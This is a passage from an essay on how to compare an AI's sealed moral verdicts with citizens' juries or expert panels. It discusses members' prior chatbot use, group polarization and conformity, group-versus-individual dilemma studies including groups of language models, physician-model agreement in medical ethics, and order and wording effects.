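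All these chatbots were instructed to push in one direction, whereas everyday assistants normally aren't. A single ordinary conversation may therefore have a weaker effect, but people use assistants for years, and nobody has measured the cumulative effect. Using a new case protects the panel only partly. No member has asked an AI about the charity and the polluted wells, but someone may have asked many times whether good results excuse a lie. In a second experiment by Lyu and colleagues, conversations about dilemmas even affected views on policies that nobody had discussed.

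"Unaided" can therefore only mean that AI gave the panel no help with this case. Organisers can come close to ensuring that, but they can't promise that AI hasn't shaped members' moral outlooks. Newspapers, teachers and churches have shaped those outlooks too, and nobody would disqualify a panel for that. But the chatbots on members' phones are closely related to the system being tested, so the panel and the AI share a source of influence.

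How much panel members' earlier use of AI matters depends on the purpose of the comparison. A panel meant to show whether today's public would accept the AI's verdict after a fair discussion can reflect the public as it is, including its use of chatbots. But if the panel's agreement is supposed to be independent evidence that the verdict is right, we need to know how much the members' earlier use of AI contributed to it.

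### Choosing a panel

Organisers have four main options, and each supports a different claim if the AI and the panel agree.

| Panel | Main weakness | What a match would support |
|---|---|---|
| No heavy chatbot users | Unrepresentative | People who rarely use AI reach the same conclusion |
| All kinds of users, with exposure measured | Needs hundreds of members | The public reaches it, and heavy use does or does not seem to explain the match |
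| Short residential session without devices | Earlier use remains | People reach it without AI help on this case |
| Assembly from before late 2022 | The AI has probably read the result | People reached it without chatbots, though the AI may be repeating them |

Excluding heavy users is simple, but it changes who sits on the panel. The lottery can still select the right number of 25-year-olds, but a 25-year-old who never uses a chatbot is unusual and may have unusual moral views. The remaining members also would not be harder for AI to persuade. In the Japanese study, earlier experience with language models did not predict who gave in to ChatGPT's argument. People who were less confident in their first answer, or found the question harder, were more likely to do so. In contested new cases, many members will be unsure of their answers or find the questions hard, so a panel of light users needs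 just as strict a rule about phones.

Measuring members' exposure to AI keeps the panel representative. One precedent is the section on participants' own use of AI chatbots in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024), a report by Stanford researchers on a public deliberation run for Meta. Organisers should ask how often members use chatbots and what for, since someone who asks for moral advice every evening has had a different exposure from someone who only writes code. They should then check whether heavy users' ratings are closer to the sealed verdict than light users' ratings are. They should compare ratings from before the discussion, because heavy users may pass on what they have absorbed from chatbots once members start talking.

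A citizens' jury is too small to compare heavy and light AI users. If ratings on the 0-to-10 scale have a standard deviation of 2.5, the averages of 12 heavy and 12 light users would have to differ by about 2 points before the organisers could distinguish the gap from chance. In a deliberative poll with 150 of each, about 0.6 points would be enough. Even a clear gap would not prove that AI use was the cause, because heavy users are likely to differ in age, education and work. Organisers can adjust for those traits, but the groups may also differ in ways they haven't measured.

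A residential session without devices is the best way to keep members from consulting AI about the case. It costs more per day and rules out some carers and shift workers unless the organisers pay for cover. Members also need a staffed telephone for emergencies, and some will need exceptions for medical or accessibility devices. Three days in one building give members less time to reconsider than several weekends would. Organisers who can afford parallel panels could keep one on site and let the members of the other go home with their phones. If the home panels ended up closer to the AI's verdict across several such pairs, AI use between sessions would be a likely cause, but so would conversations with family. For most tests, the best choice is probably a residential panel whose members also answer the questions about exposure.

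Assemblies that met before chatbots were widely used avoid the problem of members' earlier use. CTV News dates the launch of ChatGPT to November 2022, and hardly any citizens used such chatbots before then. The French convention that voted on assisted dying in 2023 therefore came slightly too late. Ireland's assembly of 2016 and 2017, which recommended liberalising the abortion law, came early enough, but a current model's training data almost certainly covers both. Only a mismatch between the AI's verdict and the assembly's would be interesting, because it would show that the AI was not simply repeating the assembly's conclusion.

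Unpublished records from before late 2022 would avoid both problems. A hospital ethics committee, for example, may have minutes from 2019, never put online, that record a case, the members' decision and their reasons. Using them would reverse the usual order of the test, because the panel would have reached its conclusion before the AI. The people who write the prompt and run the model would therefore have to work from the case description alone, and the committee's decision would go in the sealed envelope instead of the AI's.

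## How group discussion can shift a moral verdict

Even without AI, a panel may not reach its verdict through careful reasoning. People change their minds during discussion, sometimes because they hear a better argument and sometimes because they don't want to be the odd one out. Suppose the 24 islanders had each rated the charity's deal before anyone spoke, and averaged 4.6 on the 0-to-10 scale. After three days of discussion, their average was 3.8. The AI's sealed rating was 3, so the discussion halved the gap. The closer match is real evidence for the AI's verdict if the islanders moved because a witness explained what the two families had been through, but much weaker evidence if they moved because the first few speakers sounded sure of themselves.

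### How a discussion can mislead

Aristotle thought a crowd could judge better than its wisest member, because each person appreciates a different part of the question. But the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Deliberative Trouble?* (2000) that discussion predictably leads to *group polarization*, in which a group's average view moves further towards the extreme it already leaned to. The islanders' average started slightly below the midpoint of 5 and moved down, so they polarized.

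Sunstein gives the example of a jury deciding how much a reckless company should pay for injuring a child. Before they talk, the jurors favour $1.5 million on average, and the middle juror favours $1 million. He expects them to award more than $1 million, perhaps more than $1.5 million, and quite possibly as much as the highest figure any juror had in mind. "Extreme" here means only closer to an end of the group's scale. If the right answer to the island case is 0, a panel that polarizes from 4.6 to 3.8 has moved closer to it.

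Sunstein identifies two causes, the supply of arguments and concern for reputation. If 15 islanders lean against the deal and eight lean towards it, an undecided member will probably hear more arguments against it, even if everybody is honest and polite. Once members can tell which way the group leans, one who wants the others' good opinion may also express the popular view a little more strongly than she holds it. Sunstein expects bigger shifts in groups that start out extreme or share an identity, such as a political party, than in groups of strangers, such as a jury.

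*Homogenization* is a fall in the spread of views within a group, and it can happen without polarization. If half the islanders started at 2 and half at 8, and everyone finished at 5, the average would not have moved. Homogenization can distort the test by making an open question look settled. An AI that correctly predicted wide disagreement among reasonable people would then seem wrong.

Discussion can also pull a group towards the views of its more advantaged members. Sunstein cites evidence that mixed groups give the least weight to low-status members, who in some times and places have been women or people with little education. On the island, a retired headmaster's opinion might count for more than that of a cleaner who drank from the polluted wells for years.

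The order in which people speak matters too. Suppose each member's first impression is right 60% of the time, the impressions are independent, and members announce their verdicts in turn. The first two say "not permissible". The third leans towards "permissible", but she has two impressions against her one, so she sensibly sides with the others. She would have given that answer whatever she thought, so the fourth member learns nothing from it and is in the same position she was. He sides with the others too, as does everyone after him. The panel's verdict is unanimous but reflects only the first two members' impressions.

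Sunstein calls this a cascade. In this example, the first two speakers are both right 36% of the time and both wrong 16% of the time, and when they disagree, the process starts again with the next two. A large panel that works this way is therefore right about 69% of the time (0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16)), well below the 85% calculated earlier for 25 such people voting independently. Cascades can also lead two similar groups to firm but opposite conclusions, which is one reason to run parallel panels.

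Groups also tend to talk about what everyone already knows. Suppose that in a group of eight, anyone who knows a relevant fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it. A fact that all eight know then has a 94% chance of coming up, compared with 30% for a fact that only one of them knows. Social pressure can make this worse. Patricia Wallace, whom Sunstein quotes at the start of his essay, describes how members become more reluctant to mention facts that contradict an emerging consensus. One islander, a former paramedic, might know that two people died last winter while the only night ambulance was out on another call. If the panel already seems close to rejecting the deal, she may decide not to mention it.

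Finally, a member may vote for an answer she doesn't believe. Psychologists distinguish *informational conformity*, in which people adopt the group's view because they take it as evidence, from *normative conformity*, in which they agree in public but keep their own opinion. The pressure to conform may depend on which view the majority holds. *Moral conformity in a digital world* describes evidence that people conform to a majority that defends a moral rule but not to one that defends the better total outcome, perhaps because people who reason from outcomes can seem cold. But it also describes an experiment in which people conformed to both permissive and restrictive majorities.

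### Evidence from deliberative polls

Sunstein acknowledged that the small groups in Fishkin's deliberative polls are an exception to his account, since they do not polarize systematically. He attributed this to the setting, in which participants receive material on each issue. Researchers who work on these polls have since pooled 21 of them, most held in Britain or the United States. The polls involved 5,736 people in 372 small groups and covered 139 policy issues, from health care to foreign policy. Each group discussed several issues, so the researchers could compare opinions before and after discussion for 2,601 combinations of group and issue. They put every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1.

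| | What the researchers measured | Share of pairs where it happened | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homogenization | Fall in the standard deviation of members' opinions | 59.5% | 0.013 |
| Polarization | Movement of the group's average towards the end of the scale it was already nearer | 45.4% | −0.022 |
| Dominance by the advantaged | Movement of the group's average towards the starting average of its men, its better-educated members or its richer ones | 45% to 49% | −0.015 to 0.008 |

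On the islanders' 0-to-10 scale, these averages would mean that the spread of ratings shrank by 0.13 points and the group's average moved 0.22 points back towards the middle. The average participant still moved by the equivalent of two points, but not in the pattern that Sunstein describes. Advantaged members even moved slightly further towards the others than the others moved towards them.

The researchers reason that social pressure would push most groups the same way, towards agreement, an extreme and the views of the advantaged. Good arguments would push different groups in different directions, depending on what their members had overlooked before the discussion. The lack of a strong pattern therefore suggests that participants were mostly weighing arguments. This inference is sensible but indirect, because nobody knows what the participants would have thought with unlimited time and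 information.

A single panel can shift even when the average shift across panels is near zero. Groups polarized in about 1,180 of the 2,601 pairs, and the average is small partly because other groups moved the opposite way. If half of all groups moved one point towards an extreme and half moved one point away from it, the average change would be zero although every group had moved. Most of the actual shifts were small, but an organiser with one jury cannot know whether that jury is an exception.

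The direction of a shift also does not show what caused it. The islanders' move from 4.6 to 3.8 counts as polarization whether they were responding to the families' evidence or to the headmaster. A group that moved towards the middle might equally have given in to one persistent member. The researchers' measures are useful for judging a format over hundreds of groups, but for one panel they can only help identify what to investigate.

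The polls also had protections that a citizens' jury lacks. They required no joint decision, and the organisers firmly discouraged votes and shows of hands along the way. The researchers accept that other formats sometimes produce strong homogenization, polarization and dominance. The islanders were chosen at random and had a balanced briefing, as in a deliberative poll, but like Sunstein's jury they knew they would have to reach a verdict. The results for deliberative polls are therefore only partly reassuring about the islanders.

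### Moral dilemmas in groups

Energy policy and health care raise moral questions, but people may discuss them differently from a case about whether somebody did wrong. In several experiments, people judged moral dilemmas alone and then in a group. Most of these experiments measured how often people made *utilitarian judgments*, in which they approve of a harmful act because it produces the better total outcome.

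*Many heads are more utilitarian than one* (Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami, 2022) found that groups made more utilitarian judgments than their members did alone. Keshmirian's doctoral thesis, *Moral Decisions in (and for) Groups* (2021), gives the details. In the first experiment, 73 German speakers in 16 groups of four or five privately rated 16 scenarios from 1 (not acceptable at all) to 7 (totally acceptable). They then discussed eight of the scenarios for up to three minutes each and agreed on a group rating. Afterwards they privately rated all 16 again.

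In one scenario, which is close to the island case, a journalist finds evidence that a foreign government ordered a murder in Germany. The two countries are about to sign a trade deal that will create 10,000 jobs. He ignores the evidence and the deal goes through. The participants had to say whether his decision was morally acceptable.

Keshmirian set out three possible effects of discussion:

- People may want to look principled in company. Groups would then be less utilitarian than individuals, and private views would stay the same.
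- Discussion may improve reasoning, which some earlier research links to utilitarian judgment. Groups would then be more utilitarian, and so would their members when they answered alone afterwards.
- Company may ease the discomfort of approving a harmful act. Groups would then be more utilitarian, but members would return to their earlier views once they were alone.

The results fitted the third prediction. The odds of a more approving rating were about 45% higher in the group than in the first private round, and ratings in the second private round were no different from those in the first. Members seem to have agreed to group ratings that did not match their private views.

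The results of the second experiment, with 70 people in 15 groups on Zoom, are less clear. The average rating was 3.87 in private, 4.11 in the group and 4.01 in private afterwards. The first two figures differ significantly, but the third does not differ significantly from either, so some of the shift may have lasted. Keshmirian also measured anxiety, which was lower after the group stage than after the first private round. She takes this as support for the idea that being in a group eases discomfort. But anxiety was lowest after the last private round, when judgments were slightly less utilitarian than in the group. Because the group stage always came second, people may have become calmer as the session went on.

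A later study, *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups*, points to a different cause. Someone who approves of killing one person to save five may care a great deal about the outcome, care little about the rule against killing, or prefer doing something to doing nothing. Researchers can separate these motives by writing several versions of each dilemma, varying whether the act does more good than harm and whether a moral rule forbids or requires it. Someone who acts only when the act does more good than harm is sensitive to consequences, someone who always follows the rule is sensitive to norms, and someone who never acts prefers inaction.

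The study found that groups were more sensitive to consequences than individuals, but no less sensitive to moral norms and no less reluctant to act. This fits poorly with the idea that people feel less uncomfortable breaking a rule when they are in a group, since that should have made groups less sensitive to norms. It also makes the shift look less like a distortion. A panel that pays closer attention to what would happen to the island's patients, without caring less about the families, may be doing what the organisers hoped.

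Members may also be less likely to keep their private views than the first German experiment suggests. *The emergence of moral alignment within human groups* (Sobeh and Shamay-Tsoory, 2025) analysed 47 groups of four people in Israel who discussed ten dilemmas while having their brains scanned. Members rated each dilemma privately, agreed on a group rating within 140 seconds, and immediately rated it privately again. The variance of private ratings within groups fell by about 42%, and the distance between those ratings and the group's answer roughly halved.

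The two findings may not conflict. Keshmirian compared average ratings, and an average can stay the same while individuals change their minds. If three members privately rate a case 2, 4 and 6, and all rate it 4 after the discussion, two have adopted the group's answer but the average is still 4. The studies also differed in timing, as the Israeli participants answered seconds after agreeing on a group rating, whereas the Germans finished all their discussions first. The Israeli study did not follow people for longer, so some of the convergence may have faded by the next day.

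### Groups that became less utilitarian

Studies in Japan and China found the opposite shift. Hashimoto, Maeda and Matsumura (2022), in *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, asked 119 women at a Japanese university whether they should pull the lever in the switch dilemma. Each answered within five seconds, then again with no time limit. They then exchanged views for about five minutes in groups of three or four, without having to agree, and answered a third time. The share who would pull the lever fell from 52.9% at first to 43.7% after reflection and 37.0% after discussion.

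The participants also came to agree more with statements such as "I do not want to be responsible for victimizing one person." Hashimoto and colleagues conclude that many of them were avoiding responsibility rather than following a moral rule. It is unclear how much discussion contributed, because no comparison group answered three times without talking. The last drop was a net change of eight people, some of whom might have changed their minds anyway with more time to think.

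Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adolescents Are More Utilitarian Than Adults in Group Moral Decision-Making*, studied 84 Chinese adolescents and 99 young adults in 61 groups of three friends. Participants answered the switch and footbridge dilemmas alone, then met online and had to reach a unanimous decision. The adults became less willing to sacrifice one person to save five, especially in the footbridge dilemma, where only one of 33 adult groups chose to push the person. The adolescents' answers did not change significantly.

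Part of this change requires no persuasion. If each three-person group adopts its majority view, a view held by a minority of the population becomes rarer among groups, because its supporters are usually outnumbered. The table compares the choices Jiang and colleagues recorded with those this rule would produce if people were assigned to groups at random.

| Who decided | Chose to sacrifice one when alone | Expected if each group followed its majority | Chose to sacrifice one in a group |
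|---|---|---|---|
| Adolescents, switch | 77% | 87% | 85% |
| Adolescents, footbridge | 55% | 57% | 61% |
| Adults, switch | 45% | 43% | 35% |
| Adults, footbridge | 24% | 15% | 3% |

Majority rule nearly explains the adolescents' results. It also explains why the adults became less willing to push, but not why nearly all of them refused. Something in the adults' discussions apparently swayed them towards doing nothing.

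When adult groups refused to push, they blamed the five people for standing on the track or worried about legal trouble more often than they appealed to a moral principle such as not deciding another person's death, which they seldom did. An AI that refused to push because killing is wrong would have matched nearly all of these groups' verdicts but shared few of their reasons.

### Why the results conflict

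Jiang and colleagues suspect that the wording of the question matters. The German groups judged whether someone else's decision was acceptable, whereas the Chinese groups decided what they themselves would do. Imagining pulling the lever yourself makes responsibility more vivid, and the Japanese question had the same effect. But *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research that separates the motives behind moral choices, says that people are more sensitive to moral norms when they judge an act than when they decide what to do. This alone would make the German groups stricter, not more permissive. Wording could still explain the conflict if discussion mainly makes people think about outcomes when they judge others and about blame when they choose for themselves, but nobody has shown this.

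Culture is another possible explanation. Hashimoto and colleagues argue that people in Japan have more reason to avoid acts that might damage their reputation, because it is harder to change social circles there. An international survey of 70,000 people, cited by Jiang and colleagues, also found that people in Asian countries were less likely to choose the utilitarian option. But the Chinese adolescents did not become less utilitarian in groups, so culture cannot be the whole explanation. The studies also cannot separate culture from wording, because the German groups judged other people's actions, while the East Asian groups chose what they would do themselves. Separating the two would require asking both questions of groups in both places.

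The groups' starting points may matter more than either. In all four rows of the table, the group result is further towards the option most individuals had already chosen. Most of the Japanese students were against pulling the lever by the time they talked, and they moved further against it. Sunstein would expect this. The same pattern does not explain the German results, though, because the average on Zoom started just below the midpoint of 4 and ended just above it.

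Talking in a group may also differ from thinking for longer. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, reports on a study in which people who thought about the reasons for their choices became more sensitive to moral norms but not to consequences. That might help explain why the Japanese students, before they had spoken to anyone, became less willing to pull the lever. But the modelling study found the reverse for groups, so discussion seems to have an effect beyond giving people time to think.

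The island panel has to judge whether a charity may do something, so its task is more like the German one. If discussion had the same effect as in the Zoom experiment, it would move the average by about 0.4 points on the 0-to-10 scale, towards accepting the money. That is small compared with the differences between individual islanders, but it could change the result of a close vote. This estimate is a guess, because the German groups talked for three minutes about each scenario and the islanders have three days. None of these experiments included expert witnesses, and most of the participants were young.

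### Groups of language models

Having several AI systems debate the case instead of people to avoid these problems would defeat the purpose of an unaided panel, and AI debate is not neutral either. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, tested six models, including GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3. Each model first rated dilemmas alone on a scale from 1 to 7. Two or three copies of it then discussed each dilemma for six rounds, tried to agree, and recorded their final ratings privately.

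On dilemmas about harming someone directly, such as pushing a person off a bridge, the odds of a more approving rating were about 1.8 times as high in groups as in single models. The effect appeared in all six models, though for GPT-4.1 it was significant only in groups of three. On dilemmas with less direct harm, such as flipping a switch, groups did not differ significantly from single models.

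The members of each group were copies of one model, so they had no different life experiences or private facts to share, but their verdicts still shifted. The shift also seems to work differently in models than in people. Human groups became more sensitive to consequences, whereas some groups of models gave less weight to moral norms and others became more impartial between strangers and people close to them. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

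The result also matters for how the organisers obtain the AI's sealed verdict. If they ask one copy of the AI, a mismatch with the panel could arise because the panel discussed the case and the AI did not. If they seal the outcome of a debate among copies, discussion may push both the AI and the panel towards utilitarian answers, so their agreement could come from the shared procedure. A single copy's verdict is easier to interpret, as long as the organisers also compare it with the ratings that panel members gave before their discussion.

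### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to avoid pressing the panel for consensus. When a group has to agree, its members have a reason to hide their doubts, so the task itself causes some of the homogenization. The organisers learned more from the islanders' vote of 15 to 8, with one abstention, than they would have from a joint statement. But removing the pressure does not prevent the shift, since the Japanese students had no need to agree and moved anyway. It can also let a majority ignore objections that it would have to answer if it needed everyone's consent.

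Trained moderators can reduce the influence of early and confident speakers. They can ban shows of hands before the final vote, ask for facts and arguments before opinions, and change who speaks first. Equal speaking time is also worthwhile, though members may still listen to some speakers more than others. Before anyone talks, moderators can have members write down whatever they know that might matter, then read the notes aloud without names. The former paramedic's fact would then reach the whole panel even if she disliked speaking, provided she realised it was relevant. But moderators have opinions too, and one who asks one side tougher questions may replace the headmaster's influence with her own.

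Organisers can split a panel into small groups at random and reshuffle them each day. Random groups contain a wider mix of views than groups that people choose for themselves, and a confident speaker reaches only a few people at a time. But in a panel of 24, four groups of six cannot all include a view that only three members hold. Sunstein sees a case for letting people of low status talk among themselves first, because they may otherwise never develop their views enough to defend them. The islanders who drank from the wells might benefit from an hour together before they join the rest of the panel. Such groups are the most likely to polarize, however, so they should meet only briefly before the mixed discussion.

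Nobody knows how much each of these measures contributes. Deliberative polls use random groups, moderators and balanced briefings, and they don't require a joint decision. According to the pooled analysis of the 21 polls, separating the effects would take new experiments. An organiser who copies only one feature cannot count on getting the same results.

Private ballots before and after the discussion make distortion easier to see, though they don't prevent it. If the islanders vote 15 to 8 in public and 12 to 11 on paper, some of them have probably gone along with the group. To find out how much of the change comes from discussion, the organisers could give the same briefing and ballots to 24 other islanders who never meet. Both groups should take the cases in the same order, because order can affect even philosophers' moral judgments.

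The ballots also have weaknesses. Writing down an opinion on the first morning may make some members defend it more stubbornly. A ballot straight after the discussion may record a conformity that soon fades, or miss doubts that return once members are home. The organisers can post members another ballot a month later, when the headmaster is no longer in the room. They would have to keep the AI's envelope closed until the last ballot came back, and persuade 24 people not to discuss the case with a chatbot before then.

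## Expert panels as the comparison

Keeping 24 islanders away from chatbots for the month before a final ballot is difficult, and organisers could avoid most of that work by convening experts instead. Four or five ethicists could read the island case and vote on the same day. They would already know the standard arguments, so they would need less briefing. Choosing them raises the credentials problem, but organisers may accept that because the panel could get through far more cases.

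For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) had 25 American physicians each decide 50 clinical dilemmas in about an hour, whereas a citizens' jury might get through two or three cases in a weekend.

Experts are also more likely to notice that a question has a legal or professional answer, which a jury of citizens could miss even after days of deliberation. University of Miami's *Putting AI to the Test* describes a comparison of five chatbots with the ethicist Kenneth Goodman. For one decision about a patient's care, the chatbots' suggestions included leaving it to the doctors or the hospital's ethics committee. Goodman replied that only a surrogate, someone who speaks for the patient, may make that decision. If the patient has not named one, the law typically requires the hospital to find one among family and friends.

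### How often physicians agree

Experts are less useful as a standard if they disagree with one another. Soffer, Nesselroth and colleagues (2024), in *Disagreements in Medical Ethics Question Answering Between Large Language Models and Physicians*, had GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 write 1,248 multiple-choice questions on topics from an American ethics manual for physicians. All three models answered every question. Twelve practising physicians from several specialties and countries each answered about 125, working separately.

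Two physicians gave the same answer 55.9% of the time on average. A physician and a model agreed 57.9% of the time, and two models agreed 76.8% of the time. For example, the models all chose strict confidentiality for a teenager's questions about sexual health, while some physicians would have made exceptions.

The models matched the physicians 57.9% of the time, and the physicians matched one another no more often. By this measure, a model was about as close to a physician as a second physician would have been. Any comparison with experts needs to include how often the experts match each other, because nobody can interpret the AI's match rate without it. On its own, 57.9% looks like a poor score.

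### What the models share

The models' higher agreement with each other could simply mean that they were better at the task, since judges who are usually right usually agree. But in that case the physicians should also have agreed with the models noticeably more than with one another. Suppose that every question has one right answer, that all errors are independent, and that wrong answers spread evenly over the remaining options. Agreement between the two groups should then be about

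c + √((0.559 − c) × (0.768 − c))

where c is the rate at which people would agree by guessing. With four options per question, c is 0.25 and the expected agreement is 65%. With two options it is 63%. The actual figure was 57.9%.

The shortfall suggests that something which did not affect the physicians tended to lead the models to the same answers. Shared training is the obvious candidate, since all three models learned from much of the same text and their developers tuned them in similar ways. The models had also written the questions, and they agreed more on their own questions, so part of the effect may come from similar standards for a good answer. With only about 125 questions per physician, some of the gap may also be due to chance.

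Soffer and colleagues think the models' consistency might make them useful as consultants, though they also accept that physicians may disagree because several values are equally valid. Consistency is a weak reason to consult them. If three models agree because they were trained on the same texts, a hospital that consults all three gets little more than one opinion.

A study from the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, found a sharper split. For *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, Mugu, Carr and colleagues (2025) wrote 44 yes-or-no cases about patient autonomy, adapting some from a published casebook. In one, a 79-year-old man with chest pain refuses to go to hospital, and the ambulance crew must decide whether to take him. Five physicians and three AI models answered without seeing one another's responses, and the researchers used the physicians' majority answer as the standard.

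Kappa measures agreement between judges. It is 0 when they agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. The physicians scored 0.77 among themselves and the models 0.73, but against the physicians' majority, ChatGPT scored 0.32, LLaMA 0.14 and Gemini 0. The models matched the majority on 27, 26 and 22 of the 44 cases respectively, while coin flips would match it on about 22.

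If both groups had been finding the right answers, they would have agreed with each other about as well as they agreed internally, so at least one group was consistently answering on some other basis. In another case, a teacher brings a nine-year-old girl to hospital with a broken elbow that needs non-urgent surgery. Gemini said the surgeon could operate because it was in her interest, overlooking the need for her parents' consent. The law settles cases like this, which may be why the physicians agreed so well. Their kappa of 0.77 shows that they knew the same rules, but it is weaker evidence of how they would vote on a question the rules leave open.

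Mugu and colleagues then revised the prompts until the models matched the physicians on 38 to 40 of the 44 cases. For the girl with the broken elbow, ChatGPT rewrote the question to ask whether the surgeon had the necessary consent, and Gemini changed its answer. This is a reasonable way to build a tool that follows the physicians' standards, but it is a poor check on the models' judgment because the researchers already knew the answers they wanted and tested the new prompts on the same cases.

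### Harder cases and newer models

Chandak and colleagues chose cases that physicians could reasonably decide either way, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient against her will. A language model drafted each case from one in the medical literature, and physicians rejected 60 of the 110 drafts they reviewed. The 25 physicians agreed little on the final 50 cases (kappa = 0.24). In 24 cases, no more than 70% of them chose the same option.

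The researchers presented each case ten times to each of 12 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten on 82% of the cases. The models were no less consistent on cases that divided the physicians. Even when the prompt no longer told them to choose, they recommended one option in about 99% of responses.

From each physician's and each model's choices, the researchers estimated how much weight it gave to autonomy, benefit to the patient, avoiding harm, and justice. The models' weights differed from one another about as much as the physicians' did, which complicates the idea that shared training makes all models reason alike. Eight of the 12 models fell within the physicians' normal range. The other four, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, gave autonomy between 6% and 13% of the total weight, compared with 44% for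 the physicians as a group.

This does not contradict the 2024 result, because two models can weigh values differently and still reach the same verdict in most cases. Pairs of models in the audit by Mitsuyama and colleagues also usually agreed. The weights are also uncertain, since only two of the 12 models kept the same ranking of all four values when other physicians relabelled which values each option served. But organisers should not assume that every AI will compare with an expert panel in the same way. GPT-5.2 might differ from most physicians whenever a patient's wishes are at stake, while Gemini 3 Pro, one of the two models closest to the physicians, might not.

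### Who sits on the panel

The physicians in these three studies answered a questionnaire without discussing the cases with one another, and those in Chandak's study had little more than a minute per case. Discussion might have brought their answers closer together, for good or bad reasons.

Their disagreement still matters to anyone who convenes a small panel. If 60% of all qualified experts favour one answer, the majority of a randomly chosen panel of five will vote for the other answer about 32% of the time. *Parallel panels* of experts would reveal this split, and so would a cheap survey beforehand. In 1993, Fox and Stocking surveyed ethics consultants, who advise hospitals on individual cases, about a single clinical situation: life-prolonging treatment for patients in a persistent vegetative state. Fox, Daskal and Stocking returned to the question in *Ethics consultants' recommendations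 for life-prolonging treatment of patients in persistent vegetative state* (2007). Organisers could likewise send each case to 50 consultants to see how divided the profession is before seating five of them.

Relying on one expert hides the disagreement among experts. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program that learned from the verdicts of a medical ethicist. The program required a definite answer for every training case, so it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed. As the paper points out, medical ethicists disagree about principles and whole frameworks as well as cases, so an AI that matched MedEthEx's trainer would have matched only one person's ethics.

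### Order and wording

Philosophers have sometimes defended expert judgment by arguing that studies of ordinary people's moral biases do not apply to specialists. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* calls this the expertise defence and notes that it is fairly easy to test. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested it in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012). They found that the order in which cases were presented influenced professional philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's.

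They then gave philosophers a better chance to resist, in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (2015). In this study, 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 other academics judged two trolley cases. One was the switch case, and in the other the agent pushes someone into the trolley's path or drops him there through a trapdoor. Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half of the participants to think about other versions and descriptions of each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering.

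Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the two cases as morally equal when they saw the switch case first, and 56% did so when they saw it second. For the remaining philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. The specialists' larger shift may be due to chance, but the results show no sign that expertise made them less susceptible to the order of the cases. Telling people to reflect roughly doubled the time they took but did not reduce the effect.

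Wording had an even stronger influence. Participants chose between two responses to a disaster, such as a disease that would otherwise kill 800 people. One would certainly save 200. The other had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. When the question described the outcomes in terms of lives saved, 32% of the philosophers chose the gamble. When it described the same outcomes in terms of deaths, 79% did. The other academics shifted from 43% to 83%.

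Some of this may be rational, since a reader could take "200 will be saved" to mean at least 200, which makes the certain option more attractive. Schwitzgebel and Cushman answer that experts, at least, should have realised the numbers were exact. A fairer objection is that 15 seconds alone at a computer is nothing like a day of discussion with colleagues, one of whom might notice that the two descriptions are equivalent. In a 2015 blog post, Schwitzgebel responds to two published critiques of the research, which he thinks make valuable points but can be clearly answered.

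Wording can act as a *common source* in the test. Language models are sensitive to wording too, so if a case counts the people saved, that phrasing may push both the experts and the AI towards the cautious answer. They would then agree, but they might have agreed on the opposite answer had the case counted deaths. The organisers can write two equivalent versions, give each to half of the experts in a different order, and run the AI on both. If the experts' or the AI's answer changes with the version, the organisers should not count that case as a match.

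### The shared literature

Experts and language models have also learned from many of the same texts. *PrinciplismQA* (2025), a benchmark of about 3,600 questions on medical ethics, draws on recognised textbooks and peer-reviewed cases. Clinical ethicists learn the subject from these texts, and a model may have trained on them as well.

For *Are LLMs Complicated Ethical Dilemma Analyzers?*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 196 dilemmas, mostly about research and engineering, each with an expert's opinion. In their main experiment, they scored models on 51 of these cases by how closely the models' text resembled the expert's. Both the dilemmas and the opinions came from public websites, so a model could have learned the expert's answer before the test. Text similarity is also a poor measure of whether two analyses reach the same verdict.

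Experts' reading varies widely. According to Kusterbeck, a survey of 95 ethics consultants and educators found that they relied on 451 different references, 315 of which were used by only one person. A model may well have been trained on most of the 451, so it could share more references with each consultant than the consultants share with one another. But different books often contain the same arguments, and the four values that Chandak and colleagues measured are standard in medical ethics teaching.

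Experts can be a stronger or weaker check than citizens, depending on how much more they share with the AI. In the earlier example, citizens were right 70% of the time when they judged independently, and they and the AI copied a common source in half of all cases. When the citizens and the AI agreed, they had an 84% chance of being right. Suppose experts are right 80% of the time when they judge independently. If they also copy the AI's source in half of cases, they and the AI have an 86% chance of being right when they agree. If they copy it in three-quarters of cases, the chance falls to 83%. Experts are a weaker check than the citizens if they share the AI's source in more than about 64% of cases, even though their own verdicts are more reliable.

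Organisers can reduce the overlap by choosing experts from different professions. A hospice nurse, a judge and a hospital chaplain have probably read less academic ethics than three philosophers, and they have learned from unpublished cases.

### Rating an answer is a different task

Most studies that claim to compare AI with moral experts show people the AI's answer and ask how good it is, rather than asking anyone for an unaided verdict. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) is the best known. In the first of its two experiments, people rated a GPT model's moral explanations above those of other members of the public. In the second, 900 people rated advice from GPT-4o and from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah on 50 dilemmas from "The Ethicist", Appiah's *New York Times* column. According to The Decoder, they rated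 GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, and equally nuanced.

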